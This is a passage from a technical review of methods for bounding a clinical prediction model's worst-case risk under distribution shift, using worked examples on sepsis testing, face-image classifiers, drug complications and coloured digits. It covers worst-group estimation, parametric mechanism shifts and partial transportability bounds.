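They then checked the estimates against 96,574 encounters at Hospital B, in the same network. (These real hospitals are unrelated to the hypothetical hospitals A and B in the background section.) The patients' ages were very similar, and 39% were female, compared with 42% at Hospital A. But the test-order rate was 23% at Hospital B and 11% at Hospital A. The difference came from tests for lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues.

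At a share of 0.39, the worst group from Hospital A also had a test-order rate of 23%. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Its actual accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the estimate for that share and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but the method estimates a lower limit on accuracy, and the model should exceed that limit at most hospitals whose testing policies differ this much. Its accuracy at Hospital B was almost equal to the limit. The change in testing policy there may have been close to the worst possible for its size, or something else may have lowered the accuracy as well. Sepsis was more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, and the method had kept the prevalence fixed. Even a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients at Hospital A and only 97.2% at Hospital B.

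Accuracy far below the limit at the external hospital would have shown that the share was too large, the estimate was poor or another mechanism had changed. But one success does not confirm the estimates at other shares or show how well the method would work outside this hospital network. The researchers also used Hospital B's test-order rate to pick the share. A hospital could supply that rate before deployment much more easily than a labelled dataset, but matching the overall rate does not guarantee that the hospital's test-ordering policy is among those the share allows.

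The worst group also may not correspond to a test-ordering policy. The graph assumes that only sepsis and demographics influence test orders, but doctors may well order a lactate test because a patient's heart is racing, and vital signs were not among the immutable variables.

### Comparing models on their worst groups

Subbaswamy and colleagues also trained a robust model with the surgery estimator and compared the two models, each on its own worst groups. The robust model's advantage grew as the groups' share of patients shrank, and was statistically significant at shares of 0.1 or less. Those comparisons rest on few sepsis cases, since a tenth of 10,000 patients would include only about 21.

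The researchers also tested qSOFA, a simple warning score that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, on the ordinary model's worst groups. The ordinary model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every group size, even though the search had selected those groups because the model did badly on them. The researchers suggest that a regulator could use such a test to check that a model is at least as good as existing practice.

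They judged the ordinary model safe under a wide range of testing policies, because even doubling the test-order rate reduced its accuracy only slightly. But about 98% of patients do not have sepsis, so accuracy depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. A model could miss many more cases of sepsis with little effect on its accuracy. Repeating the analysis with a loss that penalises missed cases more heavily would give a better idea of the danger.

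### Choosing the share

An equivalent definition is easier to picture as a hospital policy: for patients with any given Z, no value of W may become more than 1/(1−α) times as common as it was. When the share, 1−α, is 0.39, the limit is about 2.6 times.

We can use this rule to find the share that covers a known policy. In the hypothetical hospital B, doctors test only 45% of sick patients. The proportion of sick patients who go untested rises from 26.9% to 55%, a factor of about 2.04, so the share must be 0.49 or less. At a share of 0.49, the worst-case risk is 0.315, compared with an actual risk of 0.287 at hospital B.

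The bound can be much looser. If a hospital tests everybody, testing becomes 3.7 times as common among the healthy, which requires a share of 0.269. The worst-case risk at that share is 0.45, but the actual risk when everybody is tested is 0.25. A share small enough to include this ordinary policy also includes testing only healthy people.

Li and colleagues suggest working backwards from the highest risk that users will accept. Their certificate of robustness is the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. If a hospital in the running example accepts an error rate of up to 0.28, this share is 0.62. The model is then acceptable under any policy that makes no testing decision more than 1.6 times as common as before among either the sick or the healthy. Users can discuss that statement with doctors more easily than a share.

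Another option is to set the share to the size of a group that matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues use the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of the data. The worst-case risk at that share covers every group of similar size, including groups nobody specified in advance.

### Rare, absent and tied cases

Estimating risk for a small share of patients takes a lot of data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the variance scales with 1/(1−α)², because the estimator divides by 1−α. The variance grows more slowly for a loss with an upper limit, such as an error, because only a share 1−α of patients get the extra weight. In the running example, the variance at a share of 0.1 is about five times the variance at 0.5, compared with the 25 times predicted by the squared rule. With 10,000 patients, the interval at 0.1 is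 about ±0.03.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses the same kind of tail average for software agents, proves that this slower growth is unavoidable in the worst case. With a share of 0.05, an analyst may need about 20 times as many patients to estimate the tail average as precisely as an ordinary average.

When the subpopulation's share is small, a loss model that smooths its predictions may entirely miss a small group with very high losses. The estimate of worst-case risk will then be too low, and the confidence interval does not account for this error.

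Smoothing and reweighting cannot supply situations that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which cannot be used to estimate how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department. If doctors at the training hospital had never tested a healthy person, the worst group in the running example could not contain one, whatever share of the data the group made up. The estimated risk would then look reassuring because healthy people were missing from the data.

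Discrete variables cause a more technical problem, because many patients can have the same expected loss. At a share of 0.5, the threshold for healthy patients is 0.10, which is also the expected loss of every untested healthy patient. The worst half should include about a third of these patients, but comparing losses with a threshold can only include all of them or none. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a tiny random amount to each predicted loss. This changes the worst-case risk by no more than the largest amount added, which was 0.00001 in the sepsis study.

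The threshold can also jump. For sick patients in the running example, it jumps from 0.20 to 0.60 as the share falls below 0.269. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that, when very few losses lie near the threshold, a tiny change in the distribution can move it abruptly, however large the sample. The worst-case risk in our example is steadier than the threshold, at about 0.45 on both sides of the jump.

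### Later applications and estimators

The main later application is *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors at the US Food and Drug Administration. It presents AFISP, a method that finds the worst group and then learns short rules that describe its members. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 encounters at five hospitals. The worst groups could depend on any of 91 features, including other illnesses, age and how the patient was admitted.

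The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of patients. To choose what share of patients to examine, the researchers trained a simpler model to stand in for existing practice and used its AUROC of 0.944 as the minimum. The original model fell below this minimum in the worst 10% of patients. AFISP identified 13 subgroups within that 10%. The model performed worst on patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Adding more such patients to the training data largely closed the gap.

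An exhaustive search over pairs of features found 748 poorly served subgroups, including all 13. In simulations with one planted subgroup, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time, but AFISP was much faster when there were many features. AFISP can help identify patients whom a model serves badly, though it may miss some. Because it keeps no variables immutable, its worst group does not correspond to a change in any one mechanism. All five hospitals belong to one network, so the subgroups still need to be checked elsewhere.

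Other papers use similar corrections for different questions. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) estimates how badly a rule for choosing treatments could perform if the distribution of patients' characteristics stayed the same but their outcomes given those characteristics changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses labelled data from a second environment to test whether a model's performance has dropped sharply in any sizeable subgroup. It reports that uncorrected estimates do not give valid tests.

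*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) applies cross-fitting and a similar correction to clinical trials that use an early measurement in place of the final outcome. It uses machine learning to estimate what the trial data can determine. No trial can reveal how a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related, so the framework calculates the worst case for that relationship.

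Corrections of this kind reduce estimation errors but not errors caused by a false assumption about what stays fixed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) demonstrates this with a corrected estimator of a model's performance in a known new population. In simulations, the estimator worked well when some kinds of patient were rare in the original data. Its bias grew steadily when the relation between inputs and outcome differed in the new population, because it assumed this relation was unchanged.

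## Estimating worst-case risk from stated changes in a mechanism

A search for the worst group cannot express a particular change that a hospital expects, such as its doctors ordering fewer tests. When the group could be a small enough share of patients, the worst case that search found was a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues instead have the analyst specify the change by adding a number δ to a mechanism, limiting how large δ may be, and looking for the allowed value that does the most harm.

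### Writing a change as a number

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about −1 at 27%. In the running example, the log-odds of a test are therefore −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones. A uniform change in testing adds the same δ to both:

log-odds of a test = −1 + 2Y + δ.

With δ = −1, doctors test 12% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones.

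Adding δ to the log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and it makes changes to rare and common events easier to compare. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.6 is a modest change, but adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.0001 makes the event a thousand times as common. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.0001 into 0.00015.

The general method works for any mechanism of the form

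P(W | Z) = g(W) × exp(η(Z) × T(W) − h(η(Z))),

which statisticians call a conditional exponential family. Here W is the variable whose mechanism may change and Z is its causes. T(W) is a summary of W, g is a fixed function, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. The natural parameter η(Z) is the part that the analyst shifts. For a test order, T(O) is O itself and η is the log-odds. Every yes-or-no or categorical variable fits this form, but for a continuous variable the analyst has to choose a family, such as the normal or the gamma.

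The shifted mechanism replaces the natural parameter η(Z) with η(Z) + s(Z; δ), where s is a smooth function that equals 0 when δ = 0. The simplest choice is s = δ. The analyst can also use a separate δ for healthy and sick patients, or multiply the whole natural parameter by 1 + δ. The function s may also depend on a variable that doctors now ignore, such as body temperature, provided the new arrow from that variable creates no loop in the graph. A parametric robustness set contains the distributions produced by all allowed values of δ.

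### Reweighting the evaluation data

Since only one mechanism changes, the other factors cancel when we divide the new joint distribution by the old one. What remains is the density ratio, which gives the weight of each patient. For a test order it is

w = exp(δ × O) × (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + δ)).

This is the new probability of the doctor's decision divided by the old one. At δ = −1, an untested sick patient counts 1.86 times (0.50 / 0.269) and a tested healthy patient 0.44 times (0.119 / 0.269). The average of w × ℓ over the evaluation data estimates the new risk, which is 0.262.

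These weights depend on the disease as well as the testing status, so they can represent a change in how doctors respond to the disease. Importance weighting failed in the background section's hospital B example because it used only the testing status. The method requires evaluation data with true diagnoses, but all it needs from the model is the loss on each patient.

Reweighting can give a noisy estimate because a few patients with very large weights can dominate the average. The reweighted risk may also have several peaks as δ varies, so a search over many parameters can easily stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

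### A second-order approximation

Thams and colleagues avoid both problems by approximating the risk near the training distribution with a quadratic:

risk(δ) ≈ risk(0) + δ × gradient + ½ × δ² × Hessian.

The gradient is the slope of the risk at δ = 0 and the Hessian is its curvature there. For a uniform shift, both are averages of conditional covariances in the original data:

gradient = E[cov(ℓ, O | Y)]

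Hessian = E[cov(ℓ, (O − E[O | Y])² | Y)].

The gradient measures whether the model makes more mistakes on tested patients than on untested patients with the same disease status. The variance of the test order is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. Among healthy patients, the error rate is 0.30 with a test and 0.10 without, so the covariance is 0.20 × 0.197 = 0.039. Among sick patients, the error rate is 0.20 with a test and 0.60 without, so the covariance is −0.40 × 0.197 = −0.079. The two covariances average −0.0197, so a small increase in testing lowers the risk.

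The squared term in the Hessian is larger for the less common decision. The model does worse on the less common decision in each group (testing the healthy and not testing the sick), so the Hessian is positive, at 0.0273, and the risk curve bends upwards.

To estimate these quantities from data, the analyst fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z. The gradient estimate is the average, over patients, of the product of the two prediction errors. For example, if a sick patient is misclassified and has no test, her loss is 0.69 above the average for sick patients and her value for test ordering is 0.73 below their average, so she contributes −0.51 to the average. The Hessian estimate replaces the error for T(W) with its square.

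| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Exact risk | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 12% | 0.328 | 0.412 |
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 0.301 | 0.325 |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| +1 | 50% | 88% | 0.224 | 0.225 |
| +2 | 73% | 95% | 0.233 | 0.246 |

Less testing raises the risk because more sick patients go untested, and the model misses most of those. More testing barely changes the risk, since the model makes fewer errors on sick patients but about as many more on healthy ones. If δ can range from −2 to +2, the approximation correctly identifies −2 as the worst case but overstates its risk by 0.024. At −3 its estimate is impossible, because a uniform cut in testing can never raise the risk above 0.35, the error rate when nobody gets a test.

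### How far to trust the approximation

The approximation assumes that the curvature of the shifted risk stays the same as δ moves away from 0. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. With a single δ, the error is at most half of δ² times the largest change in curvature between 0 and δ. In the running example, the bound is 0.010 at δ = −1, where the actual error is 0.002, and 0.083 at δ = −2, where the actual error is 0.024. The bound is loose, and computing it requires knowing the curvature of the shifted risk, so it is mainly useful for explaining when the approximation will fail.

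In the linear example with organ damage and test orders, the full model's error is quadratic in g, the strength of the doctors' response, so the approximation is exact even for a large change such as a reversal of the response. With a gradient of −0.5 and a Hessian of 1 with respect to g, the approximation gives the correct error of 3.5 for that reversal.

The approximation can also underestimate the error. When we fitted a straight line to a curved relation, raising the mean of X1 by 2 increased the error from 1.5 to 9.5. The exact error after a rise of δ is 1.5 + δ² + δ⁴/4. The approximation omits the last term, so it predicts only 5.5. The gradient at δ = 0 is 0, so an analyst who looked only at the gradient would see no danger.

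### Searching over many parameters

With several parameters, the gradient is a vector and the Hessian a matrix. The usual limit is ‖δ‖ ≤ λ, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The analyst then maximises a quadratic function over a ball, which is called the trust-region problem. Standard algorithms solve it quickly, even when the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The limit can also be an ellipsoid, which allows larger changes in some parameters than in others.

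Suppose we give healthy and sick patients separate parameters and set λ = 1. The search returns +0.38 for the healthy and −0.92 for the sick, a policy that tests 35% of healthy patients and 52% of sick ones. The approximate risk is 0.283 and the exact risk is 0.281. A uniform δ of −1 is a larger change, with a length of 1.41, but raises the risk only to 0.262. The smaller change does more harm because it makes the test order a weaker sign of disease.

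### The face-image experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They wrote a causal graph for nine attributes, including gender, age, baldness and lipstick, and used a generative model to produce a face for each combination. Since they controlled the whole process, they could generate pictures after any shift and measure the classifier's real accuracy. They allowed changes in the mechanism of every attribute except gender, with a separate parameter for each combination of values of the attribute's causes, which made 31 parameters.

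They ran the search on 100 simulated evaluation sets with λ = 2. The classifier's accuracy was 0.912 before any shift and averaged 0.874 under the shifts that the approximation found. Searching directly with reweighting lowered accuracy only to 0.889. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

In a typical run, the harmful shift made baldness more common among older women (from 5% to 11%) and less common among young men (from 38% to 21%). It also made lipstick slightly less common among women. The classifier evidently relied on these associations. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced its accuracy as much.

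Larger limits allowed more damage, with an average drop of 23 percentage points at λ = 8. For the shifts that the approximation found, the table compares their actual effect with two estimates made from the original data.

| λ | Actual accuracy | Estimate by approximation | Estimate by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.658 |
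| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 |

The most reliable procedure was to find a shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting. Using reweighting for both steps greatly overstated the harm at λ = 10, where the estimated accuracy under the chosen shifts was 0.130 and the actual accuracy was 0.596. A search over noisy estimates tends to pick a shift whose estimated accuracy is low partly by chance. The chosen shifts were still more harmful than those found with the approximation at λ = 10, so when the limit on shift size is large, it makes sense to try both searches and check the candidates on fresh data.

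All the attributes here take two values, which favours reweighting. For a shift in the mean of a normal variable, the weights grow much faster. Thams and colleagues give an example in which X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the loss is X itself, so the approximation has no bias. Reweighting has 1.3 times the variance of the approximation when the mean moves by 1, 11 times when it moves by 2, and more than 850 times when it moves by 3. Reweighting would therefore work poorly for a shift of three standard deviations in patients' ages.

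The experiment shows that the estimators work when the graph and the list of changing mechanisms are correct. It could not test whether an analyst would get those right, because the researchers generated the data from them.

### Stated changes compared with worst groups

Stating the change gives the analyst more control over which shifts count as plausible. Suppose we want to cover a uniform cut of δ = −2. This cut makes untested sick patients 2.7 times as common, so the worst-group method must use a share of at most 0.37 to cover it. At that share, the method's worst-case risk is 0.369, compared with 0.301 for the uniform cut, because the same limit also allows a policy that tests 73% of the healthy and 27% of the sick, which swaps the original testing rates of the two groups.

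Thams and colleagues suggest working with domain experts to narrow the set of changes. They start with a simple model that uses only the test order and result and is right for 75% of patients. If the testing policy can change in any way, the model's worst-case accuracy is 16%, which again requires testing exactly the wrong people. If the log-odds of being tested may move by at most 1 for sick patients relative to healthy ones, the worst case is 50%, at a hospital that tests nobody. If the change must be uniform and may lower the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, the worst case is 69%.

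The model is the same at every step, so the estimated worst-case risk falls only because the experts rule out policies. If they rule out a policy that later occurs, the lower estimate is wrong. The final restriction would exclude hospital B, which cut testing only among the sick. A uniform shift that matches hospital B's overall testing rate of 36% has δ = −0.72 and predicts a risk of 0.251, but the actual risk there is 0.287.

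Stated changes can also cover several mechanisms at once, while the worst-group method changes one conditional distribution and holds the others fixed. In the running example, adding 1 to the log-odds of disease, so that 73% of patients are sick, raises the risk by 0.036. A uniform cut in testing (δ = −1) raises it by 0.031. The two together raise it by 0.095, because the cut in testing raises the risk among sick patients, and there are now more of them. The Hessian captures such interactions with an entry for each pair of mechanisms.

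The worst-group method requires no family of distributions or shift function, so it can find a harmful policy that nobody thought to write as a formula. It also suits large changes better, because it does not rely on an approximation around the training data and the share limits how much weight any patient can receive. Like the worst-group method, stated changes cannot create situations that are absent from the data, because adding δ to a log-odds of minus infinity leaves it unchanged.

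### Setting the size of the shift

Past differences between hospitals are a natural guide to the size of δ. Many medical studies already measure these differences on the log-odds scale, by fitting a regression in which each hospital has its own constant. That constant plays the same role as a uniform δ. The studies often report a median odds ratio, which compares two similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals and gives the typical ratio between their odds of a test. Aoyama, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects*, give the formula

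median odds ratio = exp(0.675 × √(2V)),

where V is the variance of the hospitals' constants.

Zanetto, van de Maat and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic variation for febrile children in European emergency departments*, modelled blood tests for 3,549 children at 27 hospitals. After they adjusted for age, urgency, apparent illness and the type of infection, the median odds ratio was 2.36. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.90 for the hospitals' constants. The difference between two random hospitals has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 1.27, so about 95% of pairs differ by less than 2.5.

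If testing in the running example varies as much, we would let δ range from −2.5 to +2.5, and the worst-case risk would be 0.316. The 95% confidence interval for the median odds ratio is 1.96 to 3.48, which gives limits on δ between about 2.0 and 3.6 and worst-case risks between 0.299 and 0.337. An analyst should report that range, since 27 hospitals are too few to estimate the limit precisely.

The adjustment for patients matters because δ describes a change in doctors' decisions for the same kind of patient, while raw rates also reflect differences in who comes to the hospital. In *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis*, for example, the share of hospital stays with a test ranged from 47% to 100% across 43 hospitals. That range suggests that practice varies widely, but it can't be converted directly into a limit on δ, because a rate of 100%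 has infinite log-odds. The regression can show whether hospitals differ more in how they test the sick than in how they test the healthy only if it lets the effect of illness on testing, as well as the constant, vary by hospital.

For a model that stays at one hospital, changes over time are more relevant. According to *Temporal Trends and Clinical Implications of Cardiac Troponin Testing in Emergency Departments*, the share of patients at three hospitals who had this heart test rose from 29.8% in 2017 to 45.5% in 2023, an increase of 0.68 in log-odds. If the patients stayed the same and the change was uniform, δ was probably somewhat larger, because an overall rate averages over patients with very different chances of a test. In the running example, δ = −1.05 lowers the overall rate from 50% to 30%, a decrease of only 0.85 in log-odds. Thams and colleagues prove that each achievable overall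 rate corresponds to exactly one uniform δ, so doctors can state a limit as a testing rate and a computer can find the matching δ by trial and error.

Some methods base the limit on past variation. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) assumes that future shifts will follow the pattern of differences among several intensive-care datasets, scaled by a factor γ that the analyst must choose. This protects only against shifts in directions in which the training environments already differ, a limitation that *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes for a related method. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that past data may not determine the worst-case risk for shifts in new directions.

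*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) recommends first testing whether a mechanism has varied between regions or periods, and holding it fixed if it has not. Like the search for marks in pooled data, this test can detect only changes that have already happened.

If the new site has supplied inputs but no outcomes, the size of the shift in inputs may help indicate how much outcomes have shifted for given inputs. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compared pairs of sites in two large multi-site research projects. On its standardised measures, the shift in participants' characteristics was generally at least as large as the shift in outcomes given those characteristics. Relying on this pattern in hospitals would be risky, because a new treatment can change outcomes while the patients stay the same.

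As with the worst-group share, the analyst can work backwards from an acceptable risk. If the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 0.28, the model stays within that limit for uniform cuts down to δ = −1.45, where doctors test 23% of all patients. The hospital can compare that testing rate with its budget plans.

### Recent extensions

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, call this limit the breaking point. They fit an equation to every variable in a causal graph, multiply chosen coefficients by 1 + δ, and generate new data to test the classifier on. The analyst must model the whole data-generating process, whereas Thams's approach models only the mechanisms that shift, but can simulate large changes without extreme weights.

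In their main example, a model predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition. They weakened the link between treatment and reports that the condition interferes with work, as might happen if people began to treat themselves. They required a precision of at least 0.7, meaning that 70% or more of the people the model flags have sought treatment. Across 50 simulations, precision fell below this level when the link had weakened by 33% on average, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. The real margin could be quite different, because the interval covers only the randomness of the simulated samples, not uncertainty about the fitted coefficients, and the equations assume linear effects and no hidden causes.

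*PhysioTRACE* (2026) tests models of physiological signals that may have learned where a record came from. It reweights held-out records so that the link between source and diagnosis is the same as in training, absent or reversed, while the share of records from each source and the share with each diagnosis stay fixed. It then subtracts a control model's drop in AUROC under reversal from the tested model's drop, which removes the part that would have happened anyway. The reweighting works only if the data include every combination of source and diagnosis that the new distribution needs.

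For images, Thams and colleagues could change how common baldness or glasses were among the faces, but not how a given face would look through a different camera. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap in medical imaging by using causal generative models to show what a patient's image might have looked like with another scanner, while largely preserving the anatomy. The result depends on how faithfully the generator reproduces the scanner's effect on the image, which is hard to check without images of the same patients from both machines.

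The same idea applies to the outcome's own mechanism. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) considers a new population with known inputs and unknown outcomes. The usual estimate of performance assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same risk in the original and new populations. The paper relaxes this assumption with an exponential tilt, which for a yes-or-no outcome adds δ to the log-odds, and recalculates performance over a range of values of δ.

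### When the real change is not on the list

Suppose an analyst lists only testing as unstable, allows δ to range from −2 to +2, and correctly calculates a worst-case risk of 0.301. At a hospital where the cut in testing is only half as large as the analyst allowed for, but 73% of patients are sick, the model's error rate is 0.326. This exceeds the calculated worst case because the analyst did not list prevalence as unstable.

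Thams and colleagues warn that such a number can give false confidence. More data from the training hospital would make this problem worse, because the confidence interval would narrow around 0.301 and still exclude 0.326. Widening the limits on δ is also a poor remedy, because no uniform cut in testing could raise the risk above 0.35, but an unlisted change in the laboratory's equipment or in treatment could. It is more useful to report the worst-case risk with the mechanisms allowed to change, the limits on each, and the mechanisms held fixed, so that a doctor at the new hospital can spot what is missing.

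## Bounding risk when a mechanism is unseen or has hidden causes

Both methods described so far estimate worst-case risk by reweighting patients from one hospital. They fail if the new hospital has kinds of patients that are missing from the data, or if an unrecorded cause affects both the shifting variable and the outcome. Many values of the risk are then consistent with the data and the graph, but it may still be possible to find the highest.

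### Situations missing from the data

Suppose, in the running example, that the training hospital never tests healthy patients and a new hospital tests everybody. Half of the new hospital's patients are sick, and the model's error rate for tested sick patients is 0.20. Its error rate for tested healthy patients could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (unknown error rate),

which lies between 0.10 and 0.60. More records from the training hospital would not narrow this range, but records from a second hospital that tests some healthy patients could. Its testing policy and prevalence may differ from the new hospital's. As long as its laboratory and thermometers work in the same way, the model's error rate for tested healthy patients should carry over. If that rate is 0.30, as in the earlier table, the risk is exactly 0.25.

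### Hidden causes

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with a yes-or-no input X, a yes-or-no outcome Y and a hidden cause of both. A source site supplies data, and the model will run at a target site. The sites differ only in how X arises, so they share the rule for producing Y and the distribution of the hidden cause. Yet among cases with X = 1, about 6% have Y = 1 at the source and 34% at the target.

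This happens because X carries information about the hidden cause, and that information depends on how X arises. Taking a drug is a bad sign if doctors prescribe it only to patients who look very ill, but it gives no information about a patient's health if they prescribe it to everybody. Reweighting the source records to match the target's share of X = 1 would leave the 6% unchanged.

Results from one setting can also mislead when the hidden cause itself differs in another. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* uses the motivating example of a blood-pressure drug that looks effective in Houston but does worse than no drug in Boston, because unrecorded habits such as diet and exercise differ between the cities.

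Some graphs with hidden causes still give an exact formula, as the front-door graph did.

### Partial transportability

Even when there is no formula for the risk, it may still be possible to bound it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start with data from one or more source sites, but none from the target, and a selection diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between each source and the target. For example, one source might share the target's laboratory equipment and another its testing policy.

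Consider every set of causal models, one for each source and one for the target, that reproduces the source data and obeys the diagram. The model's risk is partially transportable if the data and diagram yield a number q such that

risk at the target ≤ q

in every such set. The bound is tight if no smaller q would do, and a tight bound is the worst-case risk. Its width comes from not knowing which causal model is true, so it does not shrink as the same sources supply more records.

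### A bound worked by hand

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to half its patients, some of whom later develop a complication. A simple model predicts the complication for everyone who takes the drug and for nobody else. The table shows invented shares of all patients.

| | No complication | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 45% | 5% |
| Drug | 15% | 35% |

The model is wrong for 20% of these patients. Suppose complications arise in the same way at a target hospital, but doctors there may prescribe by any rule.

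If there are no hidden causes, the error rate stays at 10% among untreated patients and 30% among treated ones. When a share p of patients takes the drug, the risk is 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p. The highest possible risk is 0.30, which occurs at a hospital that treats everybody.

Now suppose that doctors may also respond to something unrecorded that affects the complication, such as how ill a patient looks. We need to know what would happen to each patient with the drug and without it, which gives four types of patient:

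- those who have the complication either way
- those who never have it
- those who have it only with the drug
- those who have it only without the drug

The data do not determine how common each type is. The drug may have no effect, with 40% of patients having the complication either way and 60% never having it. The table would then reflect only the doctors' skill at spotting who is at risk. If the target's doctors gave the drug to exactly the patients who never have the complication, the model would be wrong for every patient. Allowing for one hidden cause raises the worst-case risk from 0.30 to 1.

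Data from a second source can lower the bound on risk. Suppose another hospital has the same prescribing mechanism as the target and gives the drug to 20% of its patients. Complications arise differently there, so we can't use its outcomes, but we now know that 80% of the target's patients will go without the drug.

1. At the first hospital, 45% of patients went without the drug and had no complication. So at least 45% of patients would be fine without it, and at most 55% would not.
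2. Even if the target's untreated 80% include all of that 55%, the remaining 25% have no complication.
3. The model is right about those 25%, so its error rate is at most 75%.

The bound is tight. The first hospital's data also fit a population in which 35% have the complication with or without the drug, 45% never have it and 20% have it only without the drug. If the target's doctors treat only patients who never have it, the model is wrong for exactly 75%.

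An experiment can narrow the bound further. If a randomised trial showed that 40% of the first hospital's patients would have the complication without the drug, 40% would replace 55% in the calculation, and the highest possible error rate would be 60%.

### From tables to neural networks

Jalaldoust and colleagues extend this reasoning to any causal graph with discrete variables. They describe each case by its types, where a variable's type lists the value it would take for every combination of its parents' values. A causal model becomes a table of probabilities for the types, in which correlations between types represent hidden causes. If two sites share a mechanism, its types must be equally common at both. They prove that searching only these tables gives the same worst case as searching all causal models. In the drug example, the constraints are linear equations, and standard linear programming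 finds the exact answer.

Larger graphs quickly make the tables unmanageable. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents has 2 to the power 2ᵏ types, which is 4 for one parent, 65,536 for four and over four billion for five. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore propose Neural-TR, which replaces the tables with neural networks:

1. A separate network generates each variable from its parents and random noise. A hidden common cause is noise that enters two networks.
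2. Where a source and the target share a mechanism, they use the same network.
3. Training pushes the source networks to reproduce the source data.
4. At the same time, it pushes the target's networks towards the highest risk for the model under test.

The search can often skip much of the graph. Neural-TR divides the variables into groups connected by hidden causes. If one source shares every mechanism in a group with the target, an ordinary model fitted to that source's data can represent the group, so the search only has to cover the other groups.

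In a simulated test, the outcome had ten causes and shared a hidden cause with another input, W. The mechanisms for W and for the ten causes could change. A model that used the causes and W was wrong for 1% and 4% of cases at the two sources, but Neural-TR found a target where it was wrong for 90%. A model that used only the causes was wrong for 20% everywhere. A model that used only a stable symptom of the outcome had the lowest worst-case error, reported as about 5%. As in the linear example with organ damage, an effect of the outcome can be a better input than its causes.

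### When the search stops too early

Neural-TR gives the correct bound only if it has unlimited data and training finds the true maximum. If training stops at a lower local maximum, the bound understates the worst case, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overstating it.

This seems to have happened in the published tests. In the simulation just described, the exact worst cases are 100% for the model that uses W and 10% for the symptom model. The gap is much larger in a test based on the 6% and 34% example, with a second source that shares the target's mechanism for X. For a classifier that predicts the opposite of X, Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 0.18, but the argument from the drug example gives about 0.96. At the target, 86% of cases have X = 0. The first source shows only that at least 18% of cases would have Y = 1 when X = 0, so as many as 82% might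 not. The classifier is therefore guaranteed to be right for only about 4% of cases (86% minus 82%), and an allowed set of models reaches that limit.

Another method samples thousands of random models that fit the data and takes the highest risk among them. Its bounds matched those from Neural-TR, but random draws seldom land on an extreme case, so the match is weak evidence that the bounds are correct. If the graph is small enough, an analyst should solve the problem exactly, and otherwise treat the number from Neural-TR as a risk that the model could reach or exceed. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* offers an alternative algorithm that gives bounds on the effects of interventions as formulas.

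### The coloured-digit experiment

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested Neural-TR on a standard image problem. The classifier sees a handwritten digit in red or green and predicts a label, which should be 1 if the digit is 5 or more and 0 otherwise. About a quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a classifier that reads every digit perfectly has an error rate of 0.25. Colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 90% of images at one source and 80% at the other. At the target, the rule for choosing the colour may be anything.

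All the other mechanisms stay the same, so the risk at the target is

Σ P(y) × P*(colour | y) × error(y, colour), summed over labels and colours,

where P* is the target's colour rule. This is linear in P*, so the worst rule gives every image the colour on which the classifier does worse for that label.

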